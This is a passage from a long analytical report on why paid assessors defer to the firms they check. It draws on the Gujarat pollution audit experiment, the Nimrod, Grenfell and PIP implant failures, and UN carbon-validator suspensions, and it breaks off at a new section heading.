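In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over factories that were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court required the most polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year, in addition to inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

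The plant hired and paid the auditor, but the court had added safeguards. Each four-person team needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for false reporting and void its other reports.

Low audit prices were a sign that these safeguards were failing. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed their payments reported paying 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, mostly for sampling and laboratory analysis, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The board's officials thought the reports too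 unreliable for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that the researchers found to be subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

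In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but in the first year they faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

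Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust in chimney gas, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

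| Share of dust readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Clustering alone doesn't prove that auditors lied. Plants might have cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, or industry might have persuaded the regulator to set the limit where most plants already were. But the back-checks didn't cluster in the same band, as they would have in either case.

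The back-checks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to flatter its client had no reason to report a very clean chimney as only just within the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting narrow compliance by default was cheaper than measuring. They conclude that auditors were fabricating data, which differs from both trusting a client's documents and reading ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. An auditor can hardly invent a laboratory result through unconscious bias, so the Gujarat study is better evidence about the economic pressure on auditors than about self-serving bias.

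Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings under the old system were within the limit. Auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some remained, as the 39% in the table also indicates.

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the reformed one. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system, and their average readings there were higher by 0.13 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, that is about 27 milligrams per litre, when the limit was 30. The auditors already knew how to report accurately and did so more often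 when the terms of their work changed.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

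A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had histories of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, probably because accurate audits exposed them to the most serious penalties. The board threatened closure or ordered the utility to cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the limit. In a scheme whose operator ignores bad reports, the same reform might improve the reports without reducing pollution.

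The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of the plants' costs.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test every part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. A plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor for a good report if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would have less effect if plants could still hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation. Random assignment at the old fee would leave auditors without enough money to do the work.

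A higher fee alone was unlikely to make auditors report honestly. Proper measurement raised an auditor's costs by an estimated 26,000 rupees per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, and an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. Even the second-year bonus did not cover the average added cost, because the highest rate was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. Costs varied from plant to plant, so honest work was more profitable for some auditors, but fear of losing future work probably explains much of the remaining honest reporting.

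At the start of the second year, when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, the pollution they reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed system relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus had an effect. The researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but it would have had to affect only the plants in the reformed system.

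Back-checks may also have improved reporting where the plant still chose and paid its auditor. Late in the experiment, audit firms reported more accurately at these plants if one of their readings had recently been back-checked. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If the effect is real, a scheme that can't change who pays the assessor could still get more accurate reports by repeating some of the assessor's measurements.

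The experiment doesn't show why auditors defer. The higher fee also paid for fieldwork that the old price hadn't covered, and the auditors were taking measurements that anyone with the right instruments could repeat.

### What the state adopted

The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission to change a scheme the court had created. The board put the new system into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that plants would receive their auditors at random and that the auditors would "have their work double-checked for accuracy".

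The state carried out only part of this. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped fund the experiment, reports that four years later nobody was repeating the measurements, and the board's officials were reading the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. Officials gave no reason for the delay, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain it.

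The back-check was the part that could expose an invented reading. An official who only reads the report has little chance of noticing a made-up figure just below the limit, because it looks like a real one.

A later review gives some reason to doubt the reformed scheme. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter from a 2022 report by India's national auditor, covers 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. The reviewers found mismatches between the auditors' air samples and the data from the board's inspections and automatic monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the plant's total emissions, and five of those used the wrong units for some gases. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors and didn't publish the reports. The board was also short of staff because the state had abolished 223 of its posts in 2018.

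The review shows that poor reports continued to pass after plants could no longer choose their auditors. It doesn't test random assignment, though, because it has no comparison group. Emissions also vary from day to day, so a mismatch between readings doesn't show which one was wrong. The 26 sites included power stations and refineries, while the experiment covered small and medium plants.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the reform but adopted no part of it. Neither had a system of outside auditors to build on, and as of 2019 their plants only had to certify their own compliance once a year.

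India has since written random assignment into national rules. The Environment Audit Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require registered auditors to be assigned to projects at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among the auditor's tasks, so some developers could still choose their own auditors, depending on how the ministry applies the two provisions. According to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*, the government-backed council will register the auditors and monitor their performance. The rules describe this monitoring in general terms and don't specify repeat measurements.

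### Car tests, factory audits and bond ratings

The Gujarat experiment covered only one kind of audit in one state. Studies in other markets lack its random assignment of clients to systems, but they can separate some influences that the experiment combined.

Competition between assessors can affect their findings even when the payer stays the same. In New York State, drivers choose and pay the garage that tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This fits the account of shopping for a lenient assessor, but it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would give, because places with many garages may differ in other ways. It also suggests that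 using a machine to measure the result doesn't keep an assessor honest if nobody repeats the test.

The finding complicates efforts to fix a shortage of assessors. Approving more auditors may help a carbon registry reduce delays, but if developers still choose their auditors, it also gives them more chances to find a lenient one. Assigning auditors at random would let the registry add more without this side effect.

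Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the supplier may pay. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

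These results support the concern about payment, but they also suggest that a neutral payer can waste money by sending an untrained team. The effect of earlier visits is consistent with auditors becoming less thorough as they get to know a factory. But the number of violations auditors report depends on how many exist as well as on how hard the auditors look. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay, and without a second inspection it is hard to tell whether a low count of violations is due to a lenient audit or a good factory.

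Credit ratings are closer to the difficult cases in carbon markets, because a rating is an estimate of whether a borrower will repay. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

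Using Moody's as the benchmark helps to rule out a general improvement in companies' finances, which should have raised both agencies' ratings. The rise was also limited to bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer. If Standard & Poor's had simply been too harsh when investors paid, it would be hard to explain why its ratings rose only for these bonds.

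Duflo and colleagues mention two related studies of credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors, and found that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are securities built from pools of debt. The agency's internal monitoring staff judged more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Separating the people who judge a claim from the people who deal with the client may therefore improve accuracy even when the client pays the firm.

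### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The next month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement that replaced the usual arrangement for inspecting factories. It eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories.

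The Accord, not the factory owners, appointed the engineers who examined the buildings, wiring and fire protection. The brands paid for the inspections through a common budget, contributing according to how much they bought from Bangladesh. The Accord published the findings for each named factory with a repair schedule. If an owner refused to make the repairs, all the brands in the agreement had to stop buying from the factory.

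The brands that paid for the inspections wanted cheap clothes as well as safe buildings. But unions had as many seats as the brands on the committee that ran the Accord, so the brands couldn't control the inspectors alone. The Accord also published its inspectors' reports, so workers and journalists could see what an inspector had found and whether the owner had fixed it. In Gujarat, the pollution reports went only to the plant and the board.

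The Accord's inspectors found many hazards, and factories later repaired most of them, according to the Accord's own figures. These results can't show which change mattered, because the Accord replaced the payer and the inspector and began publishing reports at the same time, in a country where a disaster had just drawn the world's attention to unsafe factories. There was also no similar group of factories outside the Accord for comparison. The Accord does show that an industry can fund inspections collectively and publish unwelcome findings on a large scale.

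### Claims that nobody can measure again

The Gujarat reform depended on a second team being able to visit the same chimney and take a reading to compare with the auditor's. With that second reading, the researchers could detect false reports and had a basis for the bonus. An engineer can likewise re-inspect a fire door, and another garage can retest a car, but no second team can take a reading of a forest project's baseline.

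A scheme could still ask a second assessor for a separate opinion, but the two could agree and both be wrong. In the earlier forest example, the developer claimed that people would clear 2% of the forest a year, when the true figure was 0.2%. Two assessors who investigate carefully might estimate 0.1% and 0.5%. Two who accept the developer's figure will both report 2%, so they would earn a bonus for agreement that the careful pair might miss. Because the developer's figure is the easiest one to agree on, a bonus copied from Gujarat could encourage assessors to defer to the developer.

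Later events provide a partial check on some estimates. One default doesn't prove that a bond's rating was wrong, but if bonds with the same rating default far more often than the rating implies, the agency was too generous. Forest baselines never produce such a record. Where one is possible, a regulator could pay assessors partly on it, though it would have to wait years for enough results.

A registry could get around this by testing assessors on questions whose answers can be checked. It might ask them to predict clearing in forests that have no carbon project, and score the predictions a few years later. It could also put an invented project with a known flaw among the real ones and see who reports the flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Such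 tests measure an assessor's skill and effort, but the assessor could still be wrong about a particular forest. An assessor that recognises the test may also work harder on it than on real claims.

Random assignment and payment from a central fund don't require a known true value, so schemes can use them for any kind of claim. The bond ratings suggest that who pays affects estimates as well as measurements. A neutral fund, which has supporters in both carbon markets and AI auditing, could reduce the pressure to favour the client. But a flat fee also rewards an assessor for doing as little as possible. In Gujarat, back-checks made that risky. Where a baseline can't be tested, an assessor on a flat fee could accept the developer's figure, save weeks of work and face little chance of exposure.

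Supervisors can reduce that temptation by checking how the assessor reached its conclusion when they can't check the conclusion itself. For a forest baseline, they could require the assessor to choose its own comparison areas, buy its own satellite images and file its estimate before it sees the developer's. A second team could then confirm that the images exist and that the comparison areas resemble the project area in population and road access. The assessor might still get the baseline wrong, but it would have had to gather its own evidence.

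## Whether a willing assessor could have found the fault

When a certificate turns out to be wrong, outsiders can rarely tell whether the assessor failed to look or couldn't have seen the fault, because the assessor's working papers stay private. A public inquiry or a court can obtain those papers and question the people who signed. Investigators have done this for an air force plane that caught fire, the cladding on a London tower block, and breast implants filled with unapproved silicone. In all three cases the assessor could have found a warning sign in ordinary records, although the manufacturers had hidden a good deal.

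These cases can't show how often assessors defer, because inquiries only follow failures. Suppose 100 products have a dangerous fault. One assessor in five defers and misses 80% of faults, while the rest are careful and miss 20%. If the products are spread evenly, the deferring assessors examine 20 of them and miss 16 faults, and the careful ones examine 80 and also miss 16. Half of the resulting disasters would involve deference, although four assessors in five are careful. Investigators also know which page of the file mattered, so a missed warning can look more obvious to them than it was at the time.

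### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot air duct. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Much of his criticism concerned the aircraft's safety case. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) gives the usual definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The people who write a safety case list the ways the system could cause harm, assess each hazard, and show what keeps the risk acceptably low. A hazard stays "open" until they have done so. AI developers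 have since adopted the format.

A reviewer of a safety case has to judge an argument, which is harder than comparing a product with a specification. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, points out that developers know more about their products than regulators do. He adds that a reviewer will struggle to tell whether the evidence is complete if it is scattered and the argument connecting it is implicit.

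BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's own project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its work in 2004. The fire risk from the hot duct, Hazard H73, was in both groups. The summary also reports that QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

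BAE had misled both QinetiQ and the project team by giving the impression at the meetings that the task was complete and deliberately not disclosing how many hazards remained open. But the deception could only work on people who relied on the meetings. If QinetiQ had picked ten hazards at random and looked up how BAE had dealt with each, it would have had an over 99% chance of finding at least one still open (1 − 0.6^10).

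QinetiQ would have learned from the reports that the work was unfinished, but not that the aircraft could burn. The project team later assessed the outstanding hazards and wrongly classed H73 as "tolerable". To challenge that, an adviser needed evidence from the aircraft and the people who worked on it. Inspecting the bay could have shown that fuel might meet a very hot pipe there and that it had no fire suppression system. A hot air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' base knew about the aircraft's condition, but *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

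Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. He also criticised spending cuts and constant reorganisation at the ministry. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and he said it had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience", in a passage quoted by The Independent. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Uncertainty about the cause of the fire would not explain why QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read.

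Payment by the manufacturer doesn't explain it either, because QinetiQ's customer was the ministry. QinetiQ may still have been under some commercial pressure. The project team wanted the safety case finished, and QinetiQ had recently become more commercial. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) reports that the government sold a minority stake to the private equity firm Carlyle in February 2003. But the project team also failed to read BAE's reports carefully, even though it was the customer for them and the air force's own crews flew the plane.

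Public officials have made similar mistakes elsewhere. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of illness. The butcher had made physically impossible claims about how quickly his meat cooled, and the environmental health officers who inspected him didn't notice. At the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, a former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

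Part of Haddon-Cave's remedy was to bring the work back in-house, with the armed forces and their regulator writing shorter "risk cases" themselves and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft playing a major role. He also wanted auditing and enforcement to be independent of those running the aircraft. An outside adviser can be independent and still know too little about the aircraft to challenge the manufacturer.

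### The Grenfell certificates

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. The flames spread mainly through cladding panels with a polyethylene core, which the manufacturer Arconic sold as Reynobond 55 PE. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), the UK construction industry's most trusted certifier, had issued a certificate for them in January 2008. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), a volume of the public inquiry's final report, reconstructs how the BBA came to issue it.

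Builders can rivet the panels flat to a frame or have them folded into "cassettes" that hang on hidden rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panels achieved class B on the European fire scale, but the cassettes burned so violently that the laboratory couldn't classify them, according to Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*. Arconic called this a "rogue result" but did no further tests to check. The European method allowed a laboratory to check a doubtful result by testing two more specimens and discarding the highest and lowest readings.

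Arconic's contract required it to give the BBA the cassette results, but it withheld them and didn't mention the test. The BBA then certified both forms, including the cassette form used on Grenfell Tower, without distinguishing between the two.

Arconic hid only some of what was wrong with the certificate. The BBA wrote that the panels "may be regarded as" having a Class 0 surface, a British fire rating that official guidance accepted for tall buildings. The tests it cited were on a fire-retardant version of the panel, and Arconic had never supplied a report showing that the polyethylene version reached Class 0. For the back of the panel, the BBA accepted tests on a different Arconic product, a solid aluminium sheet with no plastic core. It had asked BRE, which had expertise in fire testing, for advice on this, but withdrew the request when Arconic sent more information. Claude Wehrle of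 Arconic reviewed the draft certificate at least three times, and the BBA accepted his proposed wording each time.

John Albon of the BBA told the inquiry that anyone who read the whole fire section carefully would understand that the BBA had no Class 0 tests for the polyethylene panel. Moore-Bick and colleagues agreed that a competent professional should have read it in full, but still found the wording misleading. Albon's defence implies that the BBA could have found the gap by reading its own certificate.

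Although Arconic withheld a test report, the BBA could have noticed that it had no report on cassettes. The French laboratory had written in its report on the riveted panels that the class applied only to that form. The BBA could have matched each claim in the draft to a test of the same product in the same form, which is a consistency check (step 2 on the scale used earlier). It would have found two unsupported claims and could then have demanded the missing tests or refused to cover the cassettes.

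Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, made similar mistakes with insulation. It certified Celotex RS5000, which builders used widely on the tower, and Kingspan K15, which they used in small amounts. The BBA also certified K15. According to the law firm Beale & Co's summary of the inquiry's findings, neither body ensured that its certificates were accurate and based on test evidence.

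The inquiry blamed both incompetence and commercial pressure. It concluded that the manufacturers' dishonest strategies had succeeded "in a large measure due to the incompetence of the BBA", as quoted in Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*. It also criticised the BBA for an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers and for failing to manage the conflict between keeping their business and investigating their products rigorously.

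These two causes are hard to separate. An official might accept a manufacturer's wording because he doesn't understand fire tests or because he doesn't want to argue with a customer. The request to BRE is more revealing, because the BBA recognised that it needed expert help and then decided to do without it, which ignorance doesn't explain. The BBA may have sincerely believed that Arconic's extra information settled the matter, though that would mean it trusted its customer on a question it had doubted its own ability to judge.

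Arconic argued that the building's designers were responsible for making sure the panels were suitable. Moore-Bick and colleagues accepted this only in part, because designers use BBA certificates for the information they need to make that decision. Heath reports in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* that contractors and building control officers told the inquiry they had trusted the products because of their BBA certificates. They also relied on the certificate for more than it covered. The BBA read it as applying to only three colours and finishes, which included neither of the colours chosen for Grenfell.

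### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to an estimated 300,000 women worldwide. From the end of 2002 it filled implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel that it made itself. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that the French health products agency had recorded more than 7,500 ruptures by late 2013. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

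TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was PIP's notified body. Governments authorise notified bodies to assess products under EU law, but manufacturers choose and pay them. TÜV audited PIP's quality management system, and its approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them across the EU. TÜV visited the factory regularly but always announced its visits.

TÜV maintained that the fraud was "undetectable", according to AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). An auditor who announces a visit may see only what a dishonest manufacturer has prepared. But an auditor could have compared PIP's purchases of materials with its output, without opening any implants. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, so that it needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved gel,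 and it had no large stock left over, most of the implants must contain something else.

A more careful fraudster could have forged the invoices. Even then, the auditor could have asked the supplier to confirm the sales, arrived at the factory without warning, or taken implants from a distributor and had a laboratory analyse the gel. The scandal broke after a check by the French regulator in March 2010, so the fraud could be detected. By then, however, PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often, which gave investigators a reason to be suspicious that TÜV may not have had in earlier years.

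Courts had to decide whether TÜV was required to make such checks. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman with PIP implants, sued TÜV in Germany and lost on appeal. The appeal court held that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court what the law required.

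In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, as the barristers' chambers Brick Court Chambers explains, but that national law determines when those bodies must pay compensation.

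The ruling gives notified bodies an incentive to examine very little, because a body that does so is less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to examine more. The protection patients get therefore depends on what auditors ought to notice during a routine audit.

French courts disagreed about this. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable and ordered it to pay an initial €3,000 to each of 1,700 women. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, finding no fault. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed that ruling and sent the case to Paris, according to the summary in Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). By then there were other lawsuits. In January 2021 a court in Versailles found in TÜV's favour, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. In February the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became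 the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The Paris court also held it liable in May, but rejected many of the individual claims.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation decided four of these appeals together. In one judgment, the Cour de cassation (2023) held that a notified body with signs of a breach must examine the devices, check the records of raw material purchases or visit unannounced. Another judgment concerned an appeal court's finding that TÜV should have noticed inconsistencies in PIP's materials accounts during an audit on 24 to 26 November 2004. The Cour de cassation partly overturned that ruling because the appeal court had also blamed TÜV for the implants' certification since April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. If the appeal court was right about the accounts, PIP went on selling fraudulent implants for over five years after TÜV could have caught the fraud.

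The central finding against TÜV survived. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the court had definitively confirmed the company's liability for failures of control, prudence and vigilance. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two further rulings, from January and June 2024, in which the Cour de cassation again accepted that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

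These judgments show what the courts think a prudent certifier should have done, but they aren't a neutral measure of how detectable the fraud was. PIP had collapsed, and its insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The women therefore looked for other defendants who could afford to compensate them. The courts also ruled after the fraud had been exposed. Still, the finding about the 2004 audit rests on records that existed at the time.

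### What caused each failure

| Possible cause | QinetiQ and the Nimrod | BBA and the Grenfell cladding | TÜV Rheinland and PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Possible, but the manufacturer wasn't the customer | Strong: the BBA accommodated its customers | Possible: PIP chose and paid TÜV |
| Lack of competence | Poor preparation more than missing expertise | Strong: the BBA knew its fire expertise was limited | Little direct evidence |
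| Lack of access | Weak: QinetiQ didn't read the reports | Partial: Arconic withheld the cassette test | Partial: announced visits let PIP hide the gel |
| Narrow mandate | Unclear: QinetiQ never settled its role | Weak: the BBA made claims it hadn't checked | Strong: no general duty to inspect without warning |
| Deliberate deception | BAE hid how much work was unfinished | Arconic hid the failed test | PIP hid the gel it was using |

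Deception played a part in all three failures, but it only partly excuses the assessors. The Nimrod's open hazards, the missing cassette report and PIP's gel purchases all gave the assessor a reason to ask questions, though none revealed the full danger. A willing assessor could have refused to sign until the manufacturer had explained them. If PIP had also forged its accounts, or the French laboratory had given Arconic a false report on the cassettes, the same paper checks would have found nothing, and only tests of the product itself could have exposed the fault.

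The Nimrod case best supports the view that assessors rely on documents regardless of who pays them. Power describes auditors who examine procedures and files instead of performance, but QinetiQ didn't even examine the file. The ministry's own team made much the same mistake, so hiring a different adviser would have helped only if that adviser had read the reports and been willing to delay the sign-off.

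Of the three cases, Grenfell best supports the argument that assessors favour the clients who pay them. But a neutral payer would not have given the BBA the expertise it lacked. Grenfell also weakens the defence that assessors only check conformity. The BBA stated that a product met a fire rating without having the tests for that rating, so it was not strictly checking conformity to a bad rule.

In *Schmitt*, the EU court came closer to the conformity view when it decided that a notified body didn't have to investigate without a reason. The French courts accepted that principle but found that there had been reasons, which they expected TÜV to notice. If the old rules required too little of notified bodies, the remedy is to write better ones, as accountants did after McKesson & Robbins. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices does this by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers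 unannounced at least once every five years. A manufacturer can no longer count on having time to hide the wrong gel before every visit, though it could still go years between surprise inspections.

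## Whether supervision of assessors corrects deference

Defenders of the conformity view rely on supervision. Verra argued that client payment does little harm as long as others accredit the assessor, review its reports and punish poor work. Supervisors catch many faults this way. But they often work from the same documents as the assessor, so a false claim that is consistent with those documents can get past both.

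### Accreditation and registry review

An accreditation body visits the VVB's office and examines its procedures and its records of staff competence. It then watches the VVB carry out at least one real validation or verification, which accreditors call a witness audit, and reads the files of one or two projects. Someone who took no part in these steps decides whether to accredit the VVB. According to ICVCM, accreditation typically lasts four or five years, with some surveillance during that time.

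In a witness audit, the VVB's staff know the accreditor is watching, so the audit shows what they can do but not what they usually do. The file review covers very few projects. If a VVB handles 50 projects and accepts the developer's evidence untested on ten of them, two files picked at random have only a 36% chance of including at least one of the ten, and the accreditor would still have to notice the problem.

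Registries look at more projects. Gold Standard scores every report and closely monitors a VVB's first five engagements. The Climate Action Reserve, an American registry, has two trained reviewers check each verification's documents. Verra says its reviews often find problems that lead it to refuse credits or revise the number issued, so these reviews have some effect. However, ICVCM's summary of oversight at eight programmes mentions none that routinely repeats an assessor's measurements, as the back-checks in Gujarat did.

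People who took part in ICVCM's work said that accreditors and registries can also both miss problems. Accreditors may know little about how projects turn out, while registries know about the projects but often repeat the accreditors' checks of systems and procedures.

### The UN suspensions of 2008 to 2010

The Executive Board of the UN's Clean Development Mechanism accredited validators itself, and in late 2008 it suspended one of the largest, the Norwegian company DNV. DNV had validated close to half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009).

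The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* sets out five findings from a spot check at DNV's Oslo office. DNV had not analysed what expertise each technical area required, and it had not followed its own plan for internal audits. In a sample of five projects, the inspectors found no evidence that the named experts had contributed to the validation. DNV had not documented its reasons for approving work, and an unqualified person had approved one verification. These faults are serious, since an unqualified approver is poorly placed to question a developer. But none of the findings was about whether a project's claims were true, and DNV could correct several of them with better records.

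DNV continued its existing work while suspended, but it couldn't submit projects for registration or request credits. The Board reinstated it in February 2009. *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*, by the campaign group River Resource Hub, reports that the Board rejected five projects at the same meeting, all of which DNV had audited. Those audits probably predated the corrections, so the rejections don't show that the corrections failed.

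In September 2009 the Board suspended SGS, which had verified almost half of the scheme's emission cuts, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009). It later reinstated SGS too. In March 2010 it suspended the German company TÜV SÜD and partially suspended the Korea Energy Management Corporation. The Board gave TÜV SÜD six months to correct its faults or lose its accreditation (CDM Executive Board, 2010).

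TÜV SÜD approved projects despite its own concerns about their additionality, according to River Resource Hub's *Outcomes of CDM Executive Board Meeting*. If so, it was favouring the client rather than deferring, because it had looked closely enough to have doubts. More training in how to examine a project would not have corrected this.

The suspensions had no visible effect on the quality of validation. Öko-Institut's *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (2010) found that the share of projects the Board registered without asking for changes fell from 41% in the 2009 rating to 36% a year later, while the share it rejected rose from 6% to 7%. Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (2010) reported that the best validator received a D and the worst an F, and concluded that performance had not improved. But the Board may also have become stricter,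 which could have affected these results.

### Verra's rice projects and its scorecard

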